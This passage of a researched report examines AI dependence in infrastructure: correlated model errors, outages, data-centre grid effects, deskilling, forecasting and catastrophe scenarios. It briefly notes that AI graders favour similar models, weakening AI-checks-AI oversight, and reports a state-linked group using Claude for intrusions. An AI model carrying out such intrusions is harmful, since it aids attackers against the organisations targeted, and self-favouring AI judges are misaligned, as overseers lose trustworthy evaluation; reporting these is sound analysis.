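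Buying from different companies would solve this only if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and on a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

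Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them in different ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that discounts the agreement expected when both models are usually right. It also found that a model used to grade other models' work gave higher marks to models that resembled it, which is a problem for plans to have one AI check another.

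The models likely agree partly because they were trained on much of the same internet text with similar methods. Some of the agreement is less worrying, because certain wrong answers would tempt anyone. Some test questions also have errors in the answer key, so two models can be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and answering an exam question is very different from making a decision in a control room. The results are good evidence that models from different companies are not independent, but the 60% figure shouldn't be applied to any particular job.

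### When a second model helps

Suppose a company asks three models yes-or-no questions, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. The company can take a majority vote or accept an answer only when all three agree. In the second column below, the models' errors are independent. In the third, half of each model's errors fall on questions that all three get wrong.

| Method | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
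|---|---|---|
| One model, wrong answers accepted | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three, wrong answers accepted | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three must agree, wrong answers accepted | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All three must agree, questions sent to a person | 27% | 14% |

Three models are better than one in both columns. But a manager who assumes their errors are independent will think that unanimous answers are almost never wrong, when all three models still give the same wrong answer to one question in twenty. Shared errors also mean that staff see fewer disagreements, so the system looks more reliable when it is less reliable. Agreement between models is therefore only weak reassurance, though disagreement is still a useful warning. A different kind of check, such as a pressure gauge, a calculation or a person who knows the plant, catches errors that the models share.

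Protection against outages depends on separate infrastructure rather than different models. Two different models may catch some of each other's errors, but if they run in the same data centre, they go down together when it fails. Running two copies of one model on separate clouds lets one keep working when the other's data centre fails, although both make the same mistakes. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, Notebookcheck's figures imply that both would be down at once for just under three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September their problems overlapped for up to an hour and a half, about as much as independent failures would produce in eight years. Before paying for a second provider, a company should find out which clouds, regions and networks the two providers share, though providers don't always publish this.

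### When data centres drop off the grid

Electricity is the last of the layers, but data centres have become large enough to affect the grid that supplies them. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Shortly before 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects lines from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line there. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, published a review of the event in January 2025.

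1. The failed arrester caused a short circuit, and automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, as they should.
2. The switches then tried to reconnect the line, in case the fault had cleared. They were set to try three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the grid went through six short circuits in 82 seconds, and each one made the voltage in the area dip sharply.
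3. Data centres have batteries that take over during a dip. Many of the control systems also count dips. After three in a minute, they treat the grid as unreliable, move the whole site to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects it by hand.
4. About 1,500 megawatts of demand vanished from the grid, equal to five data centres the size of Colossus 1. Around 60 data centres were involved.
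5. With too little demand, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and the local voltage went up. Operators switched off equipment that was supporting the voltage, and the grid stayed stable.

Nobody lost power, and the data centres kept working. Spain's grid collapsed after losing about 2,000 megawatts of generation, but its voltage was already out of control, and Virginia belongs to an interconnected grid many times larger than Iberia's. NERC was worried because so many sites had reacted in the same way at the same moment. Planners routinely study the sudden loss of the largest power station. They did not routinely study sudden drops in demand, because customers had never before cut their own demand by hundreds of megawatts at once.

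This was a common-cause failure, caused by shared settings rather than a shared supplier. Each owner had a good reason for the setting, since repeated dips can damage expensive computers. As with the unbought backups Manheim describes, the consequences fell on everyone who used the grid. A bigger event would be harder to absorb, especially on a smaller grid. The Texas grid operator has calculated that its system could safely lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once.

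NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends that grid companies get accurate models of big computing sites, study how the sites behave during faults, and test them before connecting them. In 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind, which lists "essential actions" in the same areas and requires grid companies to report what they are doing about each one. The alerts don't bind the data centres themselves, because NERC's rules apply only to registered companies that run or use the high-voltage grid, and most data-centre owners aren't registered. Grid companies have to write the requirements into their connection agreements instead.

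AI can strain the grid even when nothing fails. In training, thousands of chips calculate at full power, pause to exchange results, and start again together. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported that this could make a data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts. Engineers can smooth these swings with batteries, or by making idle chips do pointless work, which wastes electricity.

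Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Enlit World in April 2026. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030"). Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing an average of 114 gigawatts. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) quotes an older McKinsey forecast of 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible if McKinsey's figure describes what the sites could draw at full power, since few run at full power all the time.

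The location of data centres matters more for grid stability than their total electricity use worldwide. A thousand terawatt-hours a year would be only a few per cent of the world's electricity, but data centres cluster where there are good cables, cheap land and willing utilities, so one damaged line can disturb dozens of them.

Data centres could also make the grid sturdier. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if those customers cut their use for the equivalent of 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. The real figure is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in the power lines. AI training suits this arrangement because it can be paused more easily than hospital services. But the batteries and generators that let a data centre reduce its demand when the grid operator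 asks, which helps in an emergency, also let it drop off without warning, which is a hazard to the grid.

For now, AI mostly depends on the grid rather than the other way round. AI services fail in a blackout if their backup power runs out, but a control room that loses its AI assistant can still run the grid. The two-way dependence in Buldyrev and colleagues' model would arise only if operators could no longer do some essential job without a remote AI system. Restarting a grid after a total blackout would be the worst job to hand over, because staff would need the AI system most when its data centre was running out of diesel or the phone masts connecting them to it had lost power.

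## Does relying on AI make ordinary hazards cost more?

A control room uses AI without depending on it if staff could run the grid tomorrow without the AI assistant. On a normal day nobody can tell use from dependence, because the software does the same work either way. The difference shows when something ordinary goes wrong, such as a cut cable, and staff have to do the task themselves. Whether they can depends on what the organisation got rid of after the AI arrived.

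### From using AI to depending on it

Suppose a water company has twelve pumping stations, and the town needs all of them to meet demand. Six schedulers decide when the pumps run, and each can run two stations by hand. The tanks hold enough water for 24 hours. The company then buys an AI system to do the scheduling.

1. The AI takes over the task. The schedulers check its plans for a year and find few errors.
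2. Staff and older equipment go. Four schedulers retire, and the company doesn't replace them. It also scraps the spare control panels.
3. The company cuts its spare capacity. The AI predicts demand well, so the company keeps only 8 hours of water in the tanks, which saves money and keeps the water fresher.
4. A builder digs through a cable, and the pumps lose contact with the AI for 18 hours. Six schedulers would have worked through the fault. Two can run only a third of the stations, and the tanks are empty after 12 hours.

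| Stage | How long the town has water without the AI |
|---|---|
| Six schedulers, 24 hours in the tanks | No limit |
| Two schedulers, 24 hours in the tanks | 36 hours |
| Two schedulers, 8 hours in the tanks | 12 hours |
| No schedulers, 8 hours in the tanks | 8 hours |

The table measures dependence by how long people can do the task without AI, but how well they do it also matters. A bank's staff could check card payments for fraud by hand for years, but would get through only a tiny fraction of the payments.

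A company doesn't have to go from one step to the next, but each step saves money and looks safe on the record so far. The second step is hard to reverse because the company can't quickly bring back retired staff or replace scrapped panels.

Software shows early signs of that step. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford University's AI Index, in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. The same firms employed 6% to 12% more older developers, who are best able to manage without AI, so the decline has so far fallen on the people who would one day replace them. AI may not be the main cause, because interest rates rose and technology firms cut back after a hiring boom in the same period.

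### The colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) provides the most direct evidence that experienced people get worse at a task after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. As part of a separate trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

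Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the rate fell at all four clinics.

This doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because although the days with AI were chosen at random, the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the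 periods.

The results from the days with AI are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference may be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

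| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's change was statistically significant. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so it only narrowly rules out a loss as large as Poland's.

The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had lost the tool for good and had time to adjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. An outage is more like the Polish case, because people who normally have the tool lose it for a few hours. If they need weeks to readjust, the outage will end before they have regained their skill.

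*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. One disputed result is limited evidence for general claims about medicine.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause, because researchers randomly assign who gets AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked online volunteers to solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who had started with AI solved 57% of these three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

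That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weaker participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment used a separate entry test, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the other group. The AI group also gave up on more problems in both experiments, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance.

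In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. According to a summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill programmers need when an AI writes faulty code.

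Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with AI improved more on a writing test the next day than the comparison group, although members of the public had predicted the opposite.

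Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others on follow-up questions answered without it, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they are a better test of whether people understood their own work than of whether they had kept a skill.

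How people use the AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But the participants chose how to use it, and people who ask for hints may be keener to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about a thousand school pupils that avoids this problem. Researchers gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and others a version that offered hints instead of solutions. On a later exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils without AI, while those who had used the hint version showed no detectable loss. Fan concludes that AI can either help or harm skill formation, and that no study so far supports a claim about whole populations.

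Most of these sessions lasted under an hour. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports on a much longer study of pupils preparing for China's entrance exams. Within six months of when pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had dropped by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The study relies on pupils' own reports of when they started, and it assumes that users and non-users would otherwise have progressed similarly.

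Managers could easily miss a similar decline at work because they see only the output staff produce with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI overstated what they could do without it. To find out whether staff can still do the job without AI, managers have to test them without it.

Nearly all these experiments are about people failing to learn a skill, not losing one they had. Either can leave a company without a fallback, and the difference is mostly in how soon that happens. Suppose a utility has 20 engineers who can run its plant by hand, and a long emergency would need eight of them. Two retire each year, and their replacements have only worked with AI and can't run the plant by hand. The utility still has enough engineers who can do so after six years but not after seven, even though nobody has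 forgotten how.

People who take over from an AI also have to understand the work it has done. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment with software developers, found no sign that individual pieces of code written with AI help were harder to maintain. But it warned that developers may have only a shallow understanding of large programs that AI has written.

### Pilots and the autopilot

Aviation has a much longer record of people handing skilled work to machines. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the autopilot disconnected, and the crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. All 228 people on board died. Ice in a speed sensor is a modest fault, and the plane would probably have kept flying safely if the crew had held its angle and power steady.

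In January 2013 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told airlines that it had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which flying skills fade. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automatic systems one by one. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, even though only two ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of more than 4,600 feet.

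The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much of the pilots' trouble automation caused. But it suggests that thinking skills fade before physical ones, which is discouraging for AI because AI mostly takes over thinking. The pilots' minds also wandered about 20% of the time when they used autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew with neither autopilot nor guidance. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their thinking skills only if they closely follow what the automation is doing.

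The industry's remedy is to have pilots practice flying by hand. Under FAA guidance, all airline training should include manual flying and an assessment of how well pilots do it, and FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends procedures. A 2013 rule also requires more training in manual flying, but airlines had until 2019 to comply. The problem persists. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for the Americas, cites an airline industry survey in which a significant number of pilots said their manual skills had declined.

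Even so, fatal accidents per flight fell steeply over the decades in which automation spread, though better engines, radar and training also contributed. Flying became safer overall while some rare failures became harder to handle, and a single calculation can include both effects.

### Fewer faults that each cost more

Suppose a service has ten faults a year and staff work around each at a cost of 1 unit, for a yearly cost of 10. AI then cuts the faults to two a year, but nobody can work around them any more, so each costs 8 and the yearly cost rises to 16. If each remaining fault cost 5, the yearly cost would stay at 10. In general, AI raises the total cost if it multiplies the cost of each fault by more than it divides the number of faults.

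| Arrangement | Faults a year | Cost of each | Upkeep of fallback | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the task | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| AI, no fallback | 2 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| AI, at break-even | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| AI, with a fallback | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the last row, the company spends 4 units a year on trained staff and working equipment, which reduces the cost of each fault from 8 to 2. This is the cheapest of the four arrangements. But if customers bear most of the cost of a fault, the company has little reason to choose it, just as Manheim's firms had little reason to pay for backups.

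AI may prevent operator errors, but it can't prevent a storm from cutting the power. If four of the ten faults are power cuts, AI can't reduce the number below four, and even then it breaks even only if each remaining fault costs no more than 2.5. AI also brings faults of its own, such as the AI supplier outages of September 2026.

How much harm a fault does depends mainly on whether the repair takes longer than users can wait. At the water company, an 11-hour AI failure does almost no harm if two schedulers are on duty, but an 18-hour failure leaves the town without water. A fault that hits many companies at once is also worse than separate faults at the same number of companies, because repair crews and backup suppliers are all busy at the same time.

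The sum also leaves out the AI's ordinary benefits. If the AI saves 7 units a year in wages and electricity, the arrangement without a fallback costs a total of 9, slightly less than the old one. That saving is worthwhile only if people can bear a loss of 8 all at once.

The colonoscopy figures show how much AI can help overall when the job remains possible without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a doctor gains 8.1 points on days with AI and loses 6 on days without it, her overall detection rate improves as long as the AI works on more than 43% of days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have lost some skill. If the 6-point loss is also subtracted from the gain, the threshold rises to 74%. Most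 AI tools work far more often than that. The Polish clinics' results are less favourable, since their detection rate was lower than before even with AI, but the trials are the better guide to what the tool can do.

### Does AI make the hazards themselves smaller?

AI's strongest measured gains are in weather forecasting. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, an AI model trained on decades of past weather. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a newer DeepMind model's five-day track forecasts were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, less than half the error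 of the main US physics-based model, according to preliminary figures.

AI has brought a similar gain in flood forecasting. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that their AI model could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as the existing global system could on the day. The gain matters most in poorer countries, where many rivers have no gauges.

A forecast reduces harm only if people can act on it. Days before the Texas blackouts of 2021, forecasters warned of severe cold, but some gas wells weren't insulated against it. AI forecasts may also be weakest when people need them most. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading AI models with a physics-based one and found that the physics-based model was better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models were trained on past weather, which by definition contains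 no example of a new record. Newer models may do better, but weather services have good reason to keep running both kinds.

AI can also find faults and help repair them. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 77% of the flaws and fixed 61%, up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

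AI's effect on repairs to live services is harder to measure. Meta reported in 2024 that an AI tool for investigating failures in the company's systems put the true cause among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. Such a tool can save engineers hours of searching if they can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. That tool is now old, and the companies that run the best current tools publish few comparisons of repair times with and without them.

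Quicker repair can also cause failures, because an update may be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024. If AI leads companies to issue ten times as many fixes, and each is as likely to be faulty as before, they will issue ten times as many faulty ones. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage but leaves unpatched machines open to attack for longer.

### More attacks, and faster ones

AI helps attackers find flaws just as it helps defenders, and it reduces the effort each attack takes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that cyber threats would become more frequent and intense as a result. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and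 the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

The number of successful attacks depends on both attempts and defences. If AI triples the attempts, successful attacks rise by half when better defences halve the share that succeed, and stay the same when defences cut that share by two-thirds. Nobody can say with confidence which case is closer to the truth, because many victims don't report attacks, and reported attacks can also rise because companies have become better at noticing them.

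Infrastructure is probably on the worse side of this balance. A software company can install a fix the same day, but a waterworks may have to wait until it can safely stop a pump, and the maker of an old controller may no longer supply fixes. Faster patching helps office computers sooner than pumps and switches, while attackers can look for flaws in both straight away. A fallback is valuable here because it works whatever the cause of the failure. For example, an operator may be able to open a valve by hand whether the control system has a bug or an intruder.

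### Which services could carry on?

How long people could manage without AI, and how well, varies a great deal between services.

| Service | If its AI stopped today |
|---|---|
| Power grids and water supply | Staff can run most systems as before, though unapproved uses of AI are hard to count |
| Weather forecasting | Physics-based models still run every day; some forecasts would be less accurate |
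| Colonoscopy | Doctors carry on, perhaps finding fewer growths |
| Airline flying (older automation) | Pilots can land safely, but are weaker at navigating and spotting failures |
| Software development | Experienced programmers work more slowly; people who learned with AI may struggle |
| Card fraud checks | Simple rules take over, and banks let through more fraud or refuse more good payments |
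| Chatbots and automated coding agents | They stop at once, but most users can wait |

Card fraud checks seem to depend on AI the most, because there are too many payments for people to examine and shops need an answer within seconds. These checks mostly use older kinds of machine learning, often on the companies' own computers, so an outage at a chatbot company would not necessarily affect them. Defence against cyberattacks may become similarly dependent. If attackers can find and use a flaw within minutes, even a skilled team working by hand will be too slow.

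Software development is the case most likely to change soon. Its fallback is people who learned to program before AI could do it for them, and firms are hiring fewer of the beginners who would have to replace them. Power and water companies have a better fallback for now, but it also depends on people who have done the work themselves, and the companies would lose that fallback the same way if they stopped using it.

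## Could an infrastructure failure become a global catastrophe?

None of the infrastructure failures described so far killed more than a few thousand people, and the services that stopped came back. Some researchers fear that a similar failure could kill hundreds of millions or end civilisation. How plausible that is depends partly on which outcome they mean.

### Four outcomes

In a costly disruption, services return before people run out of what they need to live, which can happen even when the failure is very widespread. In July 2012, a blackout in India hit areas home to more than 600 million people, but most had power again within about a day. A regional disaster begins when an outage outlasts people's supplies of food, water, heat or medicine, as in Texas in 2021 and Puerto Rico in 2017. It usually ends with help from places that still have power.

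Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest the death of 10% of humanity, about 830 million people today, as a rough guide to the scale of a global catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3%, and Covid-19 killed about 0.2% in its first two years. An infrastructure failure could kill close to 10% only if food or water supplies broke down in many regions at once and stayed down for months. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it depends on what happens to the survivors as well as on the number of deaths.

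| Outcome | Reach | Duration | Recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly disruption | Any | Shorter than people's stocks last | Days or weeks | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
| Regional disaster | One country or region | Longer than stocks last | Months, with outside help | Puerto Rico, 2017 |
| Global catastrophe | Many regions at once | Months or years | Years or generations, with little outside help | None from infrastructure |
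| Existential catastrophe | All of humanity | Permanent | Never | None |

Each step up in severity removes another protection. First stocks run out, then no unaffected region can help, and finally survivors have no prospect of rebuilding. Evidence that one protection would fail doesn't show that the next would.

### How a shock could grow

Arnscheidt and colleagues explain how a shock might move up this scale. They compare the world to a ball resting in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but once a push carries it over the ridge, it rolls into another valley on its own. They use the term "amplification" for the process by which a shock does far more harm than its direct impact. Feedback often drives amplification. For example, if a poor harvest raises the price of wheat, a government may ban exports to keep food at home. The ban raises prices elsewhere, so more governments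 ban exports.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that three long trends have made large failures more likely and more severe. Trade and travel have grown, so trouble can spread further. The world relies on fewer crops and companies, which leaves fewer alternatives when one fails. Most people also depend for their survival on technical systems that nobody fully understands. The paper borrows other researchers' image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall, all tied together. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

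The paper also describes latent risks, which cause harm only after something else goes wrong. People have already used most of the fossil fuel that was easy to reach. This does little harm to a society that can drill in deep water, but it might stop the survivors of a collapse from industrialising again. Survivors scattered in small groups could also become too few to cooperate or reproduce.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Arnscheidt and colleagues don't estimate how often they would turn a shock into a global catastrophe. One of their examples of amplification, the *Ever Given*'s blockage of the Suez Canal, caused only a costly disruption. The ball picture also leaves out how far apart the valleys are. A system can have many small ridges, each leading to a slightly worse state from which people recover.

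Stauffer and colleagues studied which hazards could escalate in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a 2023 report for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). According to *What could go wrong?*, a review of lists of catastrophes, they surveyed experts about 302 hazards and picked out ten that could lead to global or existential catastrophe. The ten include infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices, along with pandemics, nuclear weapons, armed conflict and volcanic aerosols.

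The ten hazards tend to share traits such as growing exponentially, crossing borders, causing irreversible changes and getting past established emergency responses. Infrastructure failures have only some of these traits. An epidemic can keep growing as long as it finds new people to infect, but a blackout stops at the edge of the connected grid. The list is good evidence that specialists take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely escalation is.

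### Farming without industry

Hunger is the most obvious way for an infrastructure failure to kill hundreds of millions of people. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped. It lists four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics; a severe solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks on many grids; and a pandemic so deadly that people refuse to go to work. None of these is a modest shock, and the study doesn't estimate how likely they are.

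The study covers maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres wide at the equator. They then used statistics to relate each cell's yield to its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. In this model each input multiplies the yield. If losing irrigation cuts a field's yield by 30% and losing machinery cuts it by 20%, losing both leaves 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. They then reduced the inputs in two phases:

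| Input | Phase 1: the first year | Phase 2: after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | None that needs electric or diesel pumps | Same |
| Machinery | Runs on stored fuel | None |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 12% of normal | None |
| Manure | Only from working cattle | Same |

The first year is easier mainly because tractors keep running. Farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, and the world's above-ground stocks include about 147 million tonnes of diesel, measured by energy content. In phase 2, cattle replace the tractors at one animal for every five hectares. Their manure would supply about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, while an intensively farmed maize field today receives well over 100 kilograms.

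| Crop | Yield loss in phase 1 | Yield loss in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Places that use the most industrial inputs lose the most. Between phases, the average loss rises from about 30% to 48% in North America and Oceania, and from about 25% to 44% in Europe and South America. In Africa the average stays at about 26%. Some heavily industrialised areas, including parts of Central Europe, could lose 75%.

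The true losses would probably be larger. The model estimates the effect of losing tractors from places that already farm without them, where farmers have the right tools, animals, seeds and skills. A farmer in Iowa who lost her tractors would have none of these. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* lists seeds, crop varieties and farmers' ability to adapt as its most important omissions. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from the harvest may do badly. Working all the world's cropland would take about 300 million of its roughly 1.4 billion cattle, but most cattle have never pulled a plough and weren't bred for it.

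The model also tends to overestimate yields when they are lowest, as they would be after a loss of industry. Its results for rice are doubtful because it predicts that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrialisation, was a 60% overall loss. Farmers could reduce the losses by planting more land, growing more beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil, and using the first year to prepare for the second. Several of the paper's authors belong to ALLFED, a group that promotes preparation for such disasters, but they have published their data and code so that others can check the results.

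### Enough food in the wrong places

If half the harvest were lost, fewer than half of humanity might starve, because people could eat crops that now go to animals and fuel. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while 36% goes to animal feed and 9% to biofuels and other industrial uses. A 45% loss would therefore leave about as many calories as people now eat directly, provided almost none went to animals or fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues likewise assume that people would switch to a mostly vegan diet.

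That food would still have to reach people. A city of ten million needs about 6,000 tonnes of grain a day, or 240 large lorryloads. Without fuel for the lorries, 12,000 ox carts would have to arrive every day, each carrying half a tonne. If the farms are 200 kilometres away and an ox walks 25 kilometres a day, each round trip takes 16 days, so the city would need 192,000 carts, plus fodder for the oxen. Many people would leave the city or die before enough carts and oxen were in place. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport survives and that farmers can get the remaining fuel and fertiliser, so their yield figures leave out most of this problem.

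The distribution of food between countries also matters. Suppose two countries each need 100 units of food. North grows 260 units, and South grows 90 and imports 10. If North loses 48% of its harvest and South loses 26%, they have about 135 and 67 units left. Together they can still feed everyone, but if North bans exports, South is short by a third while North has 35 units to spare. A small loss of yield therefore gives limited protection to an African country that imports much of its grain.

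In 2007 and 2008, the price of rice roughly tripled after several countries restricted or banned exports, even though the world harvest was at a record high. ALLFED's *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* concludes that lower yields after a loss of infrastructure would disrupt food trade significantly, though probably less than a disaster that blocked sunlight. This comparison covers only the effect of smaller harvests, but a loss of infrastructure would also affect the ports, ships and payment systems that trade needs.

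Stored food would give people some time to adapt. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that world reserves usually last four to seven months. Reserves are lowest just before the northern harvest, so the date of the failure could change how long they last by several months.

### Reasons to expect containment

Large infrastructure failures have so far stopped well short of global catastrophe. Spain and Portugal had power back within a day in 2025, and ships sailed round Africa when the Red Sea became dangerous. Covid-19 disrupted the whole world for more than two years, but food, water and electricity supplies kept running almost everywhere while many people worked from home. That is good evidence that not every serious worldwide shock will make essential services collapse. It is weaker evidence about a failure of the electricity grid, because working from home and ordering groceries online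 both require power.

Economies can also find substitutes, sometimes even for something as important as farming. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a scenario in which farming fails but infrastructure survives, the opposite of Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario. It focuses on the United States, whose large food stocks would give its industry time to start producing food in other ways. In Moersdorf and colleagues' scenario, simpler farming replaces industry. A disaster that badly damaged both farming and industry would leave people with much less to fall back on.

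Regions also differ in how much they depend on industry. Between one and two billion people may grow most of their own food. Many of them buy some fertiliser, medicine or imported grain, so a collapse elsewhere would still hurt them. But it is hard to think of an infrastructure failure that would starve a self-sufficient village as quickly as a large city. These differences make extinction very unlikely, but they do less to prevent a global catastrophe because more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities.

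### Would the survivors recover?

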